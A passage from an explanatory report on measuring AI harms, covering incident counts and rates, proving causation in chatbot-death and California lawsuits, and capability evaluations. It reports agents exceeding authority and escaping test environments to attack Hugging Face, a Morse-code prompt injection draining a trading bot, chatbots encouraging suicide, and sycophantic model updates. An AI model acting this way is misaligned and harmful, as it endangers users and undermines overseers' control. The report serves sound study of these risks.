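Outsiders also see little of what happens inside AI companies. Only 2% of the incidents in the MIT tracker occurred before deployment, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, partly because the AI Incident Database excludes most test failures. For events inside companies, researchers depend on what developers choose to publish. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* draws 21 incidents from Anthropic's system cards, the reports a developer publishes about a new model, and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic may have disclosed more, so these counts don't show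 that its agents misbehave seven times as often. A regulator who ranked companies by such counts would give them a reason to disclose less. METR adds that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to report or catch.

Disclosure can also be slow. An OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government was notified 84 days later. A database that relies on public reports would normally have nothing to record during that time. The AI Incident Database dates incidents by when they happened, so a late disclosure adds an incident to a period that had looked complete. This is one reason why, as the notes to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) explain, the totals for past years keep changing. An apparent fall in the most recent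 months may only mean that some incidents have not been disclosed yet.

### The denominator problem

Even a complete count of incidents would not show how dangerous a system is, because the count also depends on how much people use it. To get a rate, a regulator has to divide the number of incidents by the number of occasions on which one could have occurred (the *denominator*). In *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, Santoro (2026) considers the denominator the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field. Santoro points out that reported harms could double in a year because systems fail more often, because people get better at detecting or reporting failures, or because use doubles.

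Suppose, as an illustration, that the databases record 1,000 incidents involving ChatGPT in one year and 2,000 in a later year, while its weekly users rise from 500 million to 1.2 billion. The count has doubled, but the number of users has grown 2.4 times, so incidents per million weekly users have fallen from 2 to about 1.67, or by about 17%.

Weekly users are only one possible denominator. Suppose that all of these incidents are wrong doses of medicine, and that ChatGPT's use changes as follows:

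| Denominator | Earlier year | Later year | Change in the incident rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users | 500 million | 1.2 billion | Down 17% |
| Messages per week | 10 billion | 36 billion | Down 44% |
| Weekly users who ask about medicines | 50 million | 80 million | Up 25% |

The last row is the best guide to a patient's risk, since someone who uses ChatGPT only to write emails cannot get a wrong dose from it. It is also the hardest number for an outsider to obtain. OpenAI would have to analyze what its users ask about, which would somewhat reduce their privacy.

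A good denominator does not correct for poor detection or reporting. If the databases captured 10% of incidents in the earlier year and 5% in the later one, the true number of incidents would have quadrupled, from 10,000 to 40,000, and the rate per user would have risen by about two-thirds instead of falling by 17%.

Hospitals already have to choose a denominator when they calculate rates of harm from AI. Santoro describes three candidates: every output of an AI system, every decision in which a clinician responds to an AI recommendation, and every patient encounter in which an AI system is active. Suppose that AI errors harm 10 patients in a month at a hospital with a million outputs, 40,000 such decisions and 10,000 encounters. The rate is one per 100,000 outputs, one per 4,000 decisions or one per 1,000 encounters. All three are correct, but a vendor could lower the first rate without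 making anyone safer by having its software generate more alerts that nobody reads.

Decisions seem the most useful of the three, because they are where AI affects a patient's care. Hospitals could count them if electronic health records flagged them, but according to Santoro most records don't. He also wants hospitals to calculate separate rates by race, gender, insurance status and type of care, since a low average can hide a high rate in one group. In hiring, the denominator is missing. Nearly all of the largest US companies use software to track applicants, but no regulator knows how many decisions the software influences.

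The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, which serves as a kind of denominator. Its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) similarly uses shares of coverage to compare 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks. These shares reflect journalists' attention but are a poor measure of safety, because a busy month of product launches lowers the share of incidents without preventing any.

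### Rates for self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the main AI systems whose incident counts can be turned into rates. Companies in the United States must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, and the distance a car has driven is easy to measure. Regulators can therefore calculate crashes per million miles and compare companies.

Atherton's roundup for May to July includes at least six records about Waymo's robotaxis and at least two about Zoox's. Waymo's cars drive many more miles, so the higher count does not show that they are more dangerous.

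Researchers can also compare the crash rates of robotaxis and human drivers. In a peer-reviewed article in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues (2025) analyzed 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven without a human driver. They estimated that the cars had 85% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

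This is much better evidence than any database of news stories can provide, but it has limits. Kusano and his colleagues work for Waymo. Outsiders can check the federal crash reports, but those reports do not include mileage, so the denominator comes from the company. Drivers do not tell the police about every crash, so researchers have to estimate how many are missing from the figures for human drivers. The cars drove these miles on surface streets in four mostly warm cities, so the results may not hold on freeways or in snow.

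The study also provides little evidence about deaths. American drivers are involved in a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so even at that rate we would expect fewer than one in 56.7 million miles. A regulator would need several times as many miles to compare death rates, and Waymo would probably have updated its software before its cars had driven them.

Tests can have exact denominators too, but a test may not resemble ordinary use. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes a July 2026 evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, in which AI agents took unauthorized actions against real projects and people in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%. The testers had given the agents internet access and switched off some of their safeguards to find the limits of what they could do. The rate for agents that customers use could be far lower,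 and nobody can calculate it without knowing how many tasks those agents carry out.

### What incident records can establish

A well-documented incident proves that a particular harm can happen. In one AI Incident Database record, somebody reportedly used a prompt in Morse code to make a trading bot linked to the chatbot Grok transfer $200,000 in tokens. If the report is accurate, this one case shows that a disguised instruction can get money out of an AI agent. Developers can look for the same weakness in other agents, and a regulator can ask whether they have done so, without either of them knowing the rate of such incidents.

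How much investigators can learn from an incident depends on how detailed the record is. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) argues that existing reporting is not enough to understand incidents involving agents. Public accounts usually leave out sensitive material such as the agent's reasoning and browsing history. Without it, an investigator may be unable to tell whether the agent misunderstood its task or obeyed a malicious instruction on a web page, and the two causes call for different fixes. In October 2026 three US agencies published voluntary guidance that separates attacks by an adversary from "control incidents", in which an agent exceeds its limits without anyone telling it to. An article in *Eurasia Review* proposes that organizations also report near misses in a common format, covering the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed and the effects.

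The same records cannot show how often such incidents happen. The trading-bot case may be one of two or one of two thousand. Its owner had an unusual reason to notice, because the money was gone, but other incidents may go unnoticed. A country or an industry with no records may therefore still have had incidents.

Predicting whether a rare harm will stay rare is even harder. A trick that one attacker has used once may be rare because it is difficult, or only because it is new. Products also change while keeping their names, so a rate for the ChatGPT of 2022 would be a poor guide to the ChatGPT of 2026. Santoro is advising a project by the AI Incident Database, MIT FutureTech and Arcadia Impact that tries to classify types of incident by phase, from rare through rapidly expanding to endemic. The project has to estimate how widely people use each kind of system, so it faces the same denominator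 problem.

Governments could supply some of the missing numbers. If California's annual total of critical safety incidents rose from three to six, any of the explanations above could account for the rise. The state could make the figures much more useful by also collecting a measure of use from each developer, such as the number of tasks its agents carried out.

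## Proving that an AI system caused an injury

The AI Incident Database can list an injury based on a news report that an AI system helped to cause it. A court needs better evidence to order a company to pay for the injury. It has to compare what happened with what would have happened if the company had acted differently (the *counterfactual*), which nobody can observe.

### From involvement to cause

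When a patient takes a wrong dose on a chatbot's advice, it is fairly easy to work out what would have happened without that advice. The chatbot probably caused the error if the label gave the right dose and the patient had always followed labels before, but probably not if the patient had already been taking too much for weeks before asking it anything.

Depression is harder. Suppose researchers find that people who talk to a chatbot for two hours a day are twice as likely to be depressed as people who rarely use one. The chatbot might be making them depressed, but the same figures could arise in other ways:

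- *Confounding*: something else causes both the chatbot use and the depression. People who have lost their jobs have more time to chat and more reason to be unhappy.
- *Reverse causation*: the depression comes first. People who feel too low to see their friends talk to a chatbot instead.

Cause and effect can also run in both directions. Newsmax's *AGs Warn OpenAI After Reports of Chatbot-Linked Deaths* (2025) mentions a Wall Street Journal report that ChatGPT had fueled a Connecticut man's paranoia before he killed his mother and himself. Someone who is already paranoid may go to a chatbot to confirm their suspicions, and replies that confirm them may make the paranoia worse.

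Most serious harms have several causes. A teenager might have coped with either bullying or a manipulative chatbot, but not with both. In that case, removing either one would have prevented the harm, so both are causes. Proving that the bullying contributed therefore does not rule out the chatbot as a cause.

### General and specific causation

Courts often distinguish *general causation*, whether this kind of system can cause this kind of harm, from *specific causation*, whether it did so in the case before the court. An experiment might establish general causation by showing that chatbots increase dosing errors, but a particular patient could still have overdosed by misreading a label.

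In a civil case, the plaintiff usually has to prove both by a *preponderance of the evidence*, meaning that each is more likely than not to be true. A criminal conviction requires a much higher standard, proof beyond reasonable doubt.

Statistics about groups can sometimes help with an individual case. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 patients overdose in a year without a chatbot, and that 25 of every 10,000 similar patients overdose when they use one. The relative risk is 2.5. Of the 25 overdoses, 15 are extra, so the chance that the chatbot caused any given one is 15/25, or 60%. In general:

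**probability of causation = (relative risk − 1) ÷ relative risk**

The probability that an exposure caused a particular person's injury is above 50% only if the relative risk is above 2. In 1995 a federal appeals court applying California law used this reasoning in the *Daubert* case, in which families blamed a morning-sickness drug for birth defects. The court required evidence that the drug had more than doubled the risk.

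The rule can be harsh. If the chatbot raised overdoses from 10 to 15 per 10,000 patients, the probability of causation would be 33%. Without other evidence, all 15 patients who overdosed would lose their cases, including the five whom the chatbot had harmed. A regulator could reasonably act on the same figures, because it does not need to identify those five.

The formula also assumes that the chatbot never prevents the harm it sometimes causes. Suppose in one year a chatbot talks 100 users out of suicide and contributes to the suicides of 100 others. The relative risk is 1, so the formula gives a probability of zero, although 100 people died because of the chatbot. A court needs evidence about the individual in these cases, such as the record of their conversations with the chatbot.

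California's courts have refused to accept averages in place of such evidence. After the state poisoned Lake Davis in 2007 to remove an invasive fish, local owners and businesses sued together, relying on the general economic decline and the average fall in property values around the lake. According to Lexplug's *Department of Fish & Game v. Superior Court*, this did not establish causation for plaintiffs as different as a cabin rental and a drug-testing facility.

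But courts can relax the requirement to prove causation when it would be impossible to meet. The Judicial Council of California's *Civil Jury Instructions (CACI 18–01)* include a separate causation instruction for asbestos-related cancers. Nobody can tell which company's fibers started a tumor decades ago, so a plaintiff may instead show, through expert testimony, that exposure to a company's product was a substantial factor contributing to the *risk* of cancer. Someone suing over a chatbot usually knows which company made it, so the case for a similar exception is weaker.

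### The chatbot death suits

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She said the company had designed its chatbot to seem like a real person, and that her son had become dependent on it and withdrawn from the rest of his life, which led to his death. Character.AI's early defense was mainly that its chatbots' output is protected speech, an argument that does not depend on what caused the death. The parties settled in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused it.

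In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parties dispute what caused the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, encouraged his suicidal thoughts and coached him. They also accuse OpenAI of putting profit above safety when it launched GPT-4o, the model he used, as Newsmax reported.

In its answer, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death, and said that to the extent the death had a cause, Adam's misuse of the product had contributed to it. The company said that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

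Both accounts of the conversations could be accurate, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline many times and still encourage a user in between. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts make it more plausible that he would have died anyway, but they do not settle the matter, since he had lived with them for years. American courts also generally hold a defendant responsible for harming an unusually vulnerable person, even if a less vulnerable person would have been unhurt. However, courts have also traditionally tended to treat suicide as the person's own act and not the defendant's, which helps OpenAI somewhat.

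The chat logs are better evidence than most plaintiffs have. A family suing over a polluted river rarely knows what the victim drank on which day, whereas the Raines can see what ChatGPT wrote and when. But the logs cannot show what Adam would have done without ChatGPT, and they leave out anything he did not tell it.

State governments have since made similar claims. On 14 October 2026, eight attorneys general sued OpenAI. They contend that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI responded that it had built safety protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it. Eight suits add little more evidence than one would because, as Bernard and Hendrix point out in *Another Week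 of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the states coordinated, share the same lawyers and filed complaints with large identical passages.

In Florida's suit, other people's decisions come between the chatbot and the deaths. Action News Jax reports that the state refers to two shootings in which the alleged gunmen reportedly asked ChatGPT questions while planning their crimes. OpenAI says its models repeatedly encouraged both users to seek real-world support. Florida's case would be stronger if ChatGPT had given them help they could not have found with a search engine (its *marginal risk*) or had strengthened their intention to kill, but their use of ChatGPT does not prove that it did either.

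Politicians sometimes say that an AI system caused an injury without waiting for a court to decide. Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter* quotes the findings in a 2025 California bill on children's chatbots, which called teenagers' suicides after chatbot conversations "the direct result of design choices" by companies. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. Even if he had signed it, a family would still have had to prove its own case, because the finding would only have recorded what legislators believed.

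### Studies of chatbots and mental health

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages come to roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

These figures give OpenAI a good reason to care how ChatGPT responds to people in crisis, but without a comparison group they are not evidence that ChatGPT causes the crises. If 0.15% of similar people who never use a chatbot are also planning suicide in a given week, the figure shows no link. If only 0.05% of them are, there is a link, but confounding or reverse causation might explain it.

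Existing surveys do not provide the missing comparison. In a government survey for 2023, about 1.4% of American adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year, while OpenAI's 0.15% covers a single week. Survey respondents also report their own plans, whereas OpenAI infers users' state of mind from what they type. Its detection methods can also make mistakes. If they wrongly flagged one ordinary user in 1,000, these false alarms would make up about two-thirds of the 0.15%.

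A randomized trial can deal with both confounding and reverse causation, because chance determines who gets which treatment. In a trial published in March 2025, researchers at MIT and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. They then measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

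The trial's best-known result is that people who used the chatbot more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how much to use it, so lonely people may have chatted longer, and randomization does not rule this out.

The differences between the groups the researchers assigned are better evidence of causation, but they were small and mixed. People told to discuss personal topics became slightly lonelier than those who could discuss anything, but tended to be less dependent on the chatbot. The voice versions seemed somewhat better than text at first, though this advantage shrank among heavy users. Every participant used a chatbot, so the trial could not show whether using ChatGPT is worse than not using it.

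The UK's AI Security Institute ran a larger trial, with 2,302 people, and reported it later in 2025. Some participants spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a comparison group had casual conversations. About 75% of those who discussed a personal problem later said they had followed the advice. Two to three weeks afterward, their well-being was no different from the comparison group's. The trial supports one step in the argument for general causation, that people act on what chatbots tell them. It found no lasting harm on average, but it tested a single 20-minute conversation, which is very different from months of daily use by a suicidal teenager.

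Neither trial was large enough to study suicide. If 0.15% of people show signs of suicidal planning in a given week, we would expect one or two of the 981 participants in the MIT trial to show them. A trial would need about 16,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Detecting a doubling in deaths by suicide would require more than ten times as many people, followed for a year. An ethics committee would also require researchers to step in when participants were in danger, which would change the result.

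Researchers could learn more from changes companies have already made. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively agreeable, and withdrew it within days. If signs of psychosis in users' conversations rose that week and fell after the withdrawal, it would be hard to blame loneliness or unemployment, which would not have changed so quickly. Even then, the rise might only mean that people reveal more to a more agreeable chatbot. Only OpenAI has the conversations needed for this analysis.

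There is still little evidence of general causation for suicide and psychosis. A family can nevertheless win a case if experts persuade a jury that conversations with an AI system were a substantial factor in a death. Weak statistics on the average user would not necessarily prevent that.

### Young workers

Economists have the same difficulty with jobs, though they have much better data on the outcome. The "Canaries" study, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford, tracks monthly employment using records from ADP, a large American payroll company. In the August 2026 update, they found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The first version, a year earlier, put the relative decline at 13%.

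The payroll records do not show why a company hired fewer young people, so the economists infer the cause by comparing groups. A slowdown across the whole economy should also have hurt young people in occupations less exposed to AI. If a profession were shrinking for reasons unrelated to AI, its older workers should have been hurt as well, but in the original study they fared much better than the young ones. AI could explain this pattern because it can do many of the routine tasks that companies used to give to beginners.

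Remote work could explain it too. Most jobs that are highly exposed to AI are done at a computer, which also makes them easy to do from home. Beginners learn partly by sitting near experienced colleagues. Natalia Emanuel, Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais found that software engineers at one large company got more feedback on their code when their team sat together, and that junior engineers benefited most. A company whose senior staff work from home may decide that beginners are no longer worth training, even if it never uses AI.

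At first sight, the timing suggests that AI, not remote work, caused the gap. Offices closed in 2020, but the gap opened only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Remote work could still be the cause if companies were hiring almost anyone they could find in 2021, which would have hidden its effect until the hiring boom ended.

A more direct check is to look at jobs that AI can partly do but that people can't easily do from home. Receptionists, for example, mostly have to be on site, but AI can answer many of their calls. If employment has also fallen among young receptionists, remote work cannot be the reason. In their original study, Brynjolfsson and his colleagues left out occupations that people can do remotely and still found a decline. This is evidence that remote work isn't the whole explanation, though remote work may still account for part of the 19%.

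The two causes might also reinforce each other, as when a manager who finds it tiresome to train a beginner by video gives the work to an AI system instead. How much of the gap is due to AI matters for policy, because a tax on AI or a slower rollout would do little for young people whose problem was that nobody was in the office to teach them.

### California's suit against OpenAI

In some cases, causation is easy to prove. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. Nobody disputes that OpenAI's agents carried out the attack, and it would not have happened without OpenAI's test. It is harder for the state to show a harm that the law recognizes.

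In *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment, and ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI has called it a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). An OpenAI spokesman told NPR that the state seemed to be singling out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026).

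Bonta also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

The state's first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. For the part about misleading safety statements, the state has to show only that the public was likely to be deceived, as the California Court of Appeal explained in a 2022 case against Johnson & Johnson. It does not have to find a victim. California's *Business and Professions Code section 17204* allows a private person to sue under the same law only after losing money or property because of the practice.

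The Johnson & Johnson case shows that a state can win a large penalty without proving specific causation. The company had played down the risks of pelvic mesh, an implant for women. In the *Statement of Decision*, the trial judge found by a preponderance of the evidence that its marketing was likely to deceive doctors and patients. The judge counted 275,195 violations of two consumer protection laws, including individual visits to a website, and imposed a penalty of $1,250 for each, or about $344 million, which the appeals court later reduced to about $302 million. Although the state did not have to trace any one patient's pain to a particular leaflet, the judge justified the size of the penalty partly by the chronic pain that some patients had suffered.

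California is asking for $2,500 from each OpenAI defendant for each violation. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the two named defendants would owe a total of $400,000. If it counted one for each of 100,000 visits to a misleading web page, they could owe $500 million. The size of the penalty may depend more on how many people read OpenAI's assurances than on how much damage its agents did.

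Four nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX under the same law four days earlier. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists many of the same kinds of incidents, but as private plaintiffs, the nonprofits must show that they themselves lost money or property. California's supreme court made this easier in 2023, when it held that an organization can qualify if it diverts staff time to counter an unfair practice.

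The state also claims that OpenAI has created a *public nuisance*, a condition that interferes with the rights of a whole community, such as a blocked road or a polluted river. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 2020. Public Nuisance* (2025), a private person who sues generally must have suffered a different type of harm from the general public, and the defendant's conduct must have been a substantial factor in causing it. Hugging Face could probably meet this test by pointing to the cost of repairing its systems, but a hospital that only feared being harmed next probably could not. Lexplug's *Koll-Irvine Center Property Owners Ass'n v. County of Orange* describes how property owners near jet-fuel tanks lost their case because their fear of a catastrophe, and the higher insurance premiums it caused, differed from the public's harm only in degree.

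A state must prove a substantial and unreasonable interference with a public right, but it does not need to have been injured itself. According to the Judicial Council of California, an interference is substantial if it causes significant harm, and unreasonable if that harm outweighs the social value of the conduct. The state must also connect the defendant's conduct to the "threatened harm", and courts have treated fire hazards as nuisances before anything burned. Bonta relies on a similar idea when he warns of attacks on power grids and hospitals, which OpenAI's agents have not carried out.

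OpenAI can argue that a few break-ins are not significant harm to the public, and that testing dangerous models to make them safer has great social value. It can also say that a fire hazard lasts until someone removes it, whereas the company has strengthened its test environments since July. The state's best answer is probably to point to the later incidents, if it can show they happened after those changes.

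Courts have allowed nuisance claims over new products before. In 2024, the federal court for the Northern District of California allowed school districts to proceed with claims against social media companies over harm to students. It rejected the companies' argument that the claims stretched the law too far, and called public nuisance a "flexible mechanism" for dealing with new ways of causing harm. The court did not decide whether the companies had caused the harm. Its ruling also does not bind the state court in San Francisco, which has not yet ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law.

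## Benchmark results and tests of dangerous capabilities

A court looks at an injury that has already happened, but testers can look for danger earlier with a *capability evaluation*. This checks whether a model can do something that would be dangerous if somebody misused the model or it acted without authorization. The virology test that Newsom's working group cited is an example. These tests produce precise scores, but inferring danger from a score requires several further assumptions.

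### From a threat to a score

The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a test from April 2026. The institute (AISI) wanted to know whether Claude Mythos Preview, a model made by Anthropic, could take over a company's computer network. An evaluation like this has five steps:

1. *Choose a threat.* Here, an attacker has got into a company's network and wants to control all of it.
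2. *Choose tasks that stand in for the threat.* Testers can't let a model loose on a real company, so AISI built a simulated network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours.
3. *Give the model tools and effort.* AISI connected the model to the network, told it to attack, and let it use up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes).
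4. *Score the result.* Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done. On average it completed 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.
5. *Compare the score with a threshold.* Testers should set the threshold in advance, so that nobody can move it after seeing the result.

AISI published its result without a threshold. Some developers write thresholds into their own safety frameworks, along with the precautions they will take if a model crosses one.

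### What three successes in ten attempts show

Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts, but ten attempts are too few to describe it as 30% reliable at this task. The 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. If the true rate were 7%, three or more successes would happen in only about one in 40 such tests, and if it were 65%, three or fewer would be about as rare.

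Even the bottom of that range could be worrying. If attempts are independent, an attacker who succeeds 7% of the time has about an even chance of getting in at least once in ten tries. But the attempts may not be independent, since a company that notices the first one can lock the attacker out.

A month later, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported AISI's results for a newer version of the same model. The newer version took over the network in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for both the April version and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The difference between the two versions is weak evidence of improvement, because two equally good versions would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. Stronger evidence comes from AISI's second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which the newer version completed in 3 of 10 attempts and the April version could not complete.

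The interval covers only chance variation between repeated attempts at the same network. Nobody knows how much the success rate would differ on another company's network, and a thousand more attempts at The Last Ones would not help much. To find out, AISI would need to build more networks.

The simulation also differs from a real attack in several ways:

- *Defenders.* Nobody was watching the simulated network, which lacked the usual defensive software, and the model lost nothing by triggering alerts.
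- *Access.* The model started inside the network. A real attacker has to break in first, and also needs access to a capable model that will not refuse to help.
- *Intent.* AISI told the model to attack. The result does not show how many people want to do this, or whether the model would ever do it unprompted.

AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given it access, but could not say for sure whether it could attack well-defended ones. This finding should concern small businesses with nobody monitoring their networks, though it does not show that AI can hack companies in general.

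### Ruling a danger out

Because The Last Ones is easier than a real attack, a failure can be more informative than a success. A model that cannot take over an undefended network, even with good tools and plenty of time, is very unlikely to take over a defended one, but success doesn't show whether a model could beat defenders.

To rule out a danger, testers should make the task easier than the real one and give the model as much help as they can. To show that a danger is present, they need a task as close as possible to the real one. Testers can clear a model that fails the easier test, but if it passes, they have only a reason to suspect a danger, not confirmation of it.

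Failing a test is evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability only if the model failed for a reason related to that capability. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the test did not properly measure its ability to attack the industrial part. AISI warned that the failure did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. A regulator who had taken the failure as evidence of safety would have had to reconsider within weeks.

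Showing that a model rarely succeeds also takes many attempts. If a model fails all ten attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 31%, based on the same kind of interval as before. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 370 failures in a row.

### OpenAI's Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the company first published in 2023, sets thresholds for several dangerous capabilities. The highest threshold for hacking is called Critical. A model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions:

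- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws (*zero-days*) of every severity level, in many well-protected critical systems, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, when someone has given it only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a then-unreleased model, had reached the Critical level. Earlier models had reached only High, the level below. Without waiting for proof, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. In effect, anyone who claimed that Astra was below the threshold had to prove it.

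By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes three kinds of evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. But some of those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws made public more recently, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on these than OpenAI's previous model, and in the process found and used two flaws nobody had reported.

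For the third kind of evidence, experts had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra built an attack that ran commands on a computer when the browser opened a web file. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

The expert tests are the most convincing evidence. Astra could not have memorized flaws that nobody knew about, and inferring real-world capability from a working attack on real software requires far fewer assumptions than inferring it from a score in a simulation. But the threshold refers to "many" critical systems, and OpenAI's account describes only a few targets, so the company had to use its judgment to extrapolate from those to "many".

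The finding led OpenAI to delay parts of its work on Astra while it strengthened its safeguards, and to restrict the model's release. When the release began on 3 September, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced hacking work, and OpenAI planned to extend that access to people who defend computer systems. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the framework requires safeguards for a model like this even inside the company, and employees could use Astra models only after the models passed an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model stays within the limits set for it.

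Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may wrongly block customers' legitimate activity as misuse, even when the work is unrelated to security.

The test was only one reason for what OpenAI did that summer. The company tied its two-week pause in some training to the Hugging Face breach, which did not involve Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the breach and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for more urgent work on safeguards. OpenAI also wrote the threshold, decided that Astra had met it and decided which safeguards were good enough, so the rating depends heavily on the company's own judgment.

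### Whether a test measures what its name suggests

Suppose a benchmark for the dosing chatbot has 500 multiple-choice questions about medicines. A score of 95% shows that the chatbot can accurately answer many questions about doses. But real patients forget to mention their weight or the other pills they take, and the benchmark does not measure whether the chatbot asks for this information. If the developer presents the score as a measure of "patient safety", the benchmark has poor *construct validity*, which is the degree to which a test measures what people say it measures.

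In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences. Nearly half of the benchmark creators' definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness", which people understand in many ways. Only 53.4% of the articles gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

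Small choices about which questions to include can greatly affect what a benchmark measures. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that reuses problems from a mathematics exam taken without calculators. The examiners picked numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how well it does with larger numbers.

The review covers research published by 2024 and excludes company and government tests that were not published at a conference, so regulators cannot use it to judge how good AISI's or OpenAI's evaluations are. It does suggest questions to ask about them, starting with how the testers define the danger.

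A safety benchmark can also measure general ability by accident. To check for this, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested a few dozen language models on 12 ordinary benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics and common sense, and combined each model's results into one capability score. They then tested the same models on safety benchmarks and calculated how closely the models' safety rankings matched their capability rankings, where 100% is a perfect match and 0% is no relationship.

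Scores on MT-Bench, a popular test of how well chatbots' answers fit human preferences, had a 78.7% correlation with capability. The ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, so MT-Bench was at least as good a measure of capability as they were. A company could train a larger model, get a higher score on such a "safety" benchmark, and advertise that as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing".

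Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in tests for bias when they ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks for *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. In the bias benchmark BBQ, for example, a model may be told only that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased, or it may just be bad at reasoning. The model rankings from BBQ's accuracy score matched those from reasoning benchmarks more closely than those from other bias benchmarks.

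BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies report when they release a model. A regulator worried about discrimination in hiring could see the score improve and conclude that the model had become fairer, when it had only become better at logic puzzles.

Desai and colleagues also found that different benchmarks for the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. They do not take this as proof that the benchmarks are bad, since a concept like bias may have several parts that do not correlate. Still, a law requiring "a bias test" would let a developer pick the benchmark on which its model did best.

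It is a problem to use a test score that rises with general ability as evidence that a model has become safer. For some tests, though, the correlation is appropriate. We would expect a smarter model to be better at hacking, so a hacking test whose scores did not rise with general ability would be suspicious.

### Errors in the tests themselves

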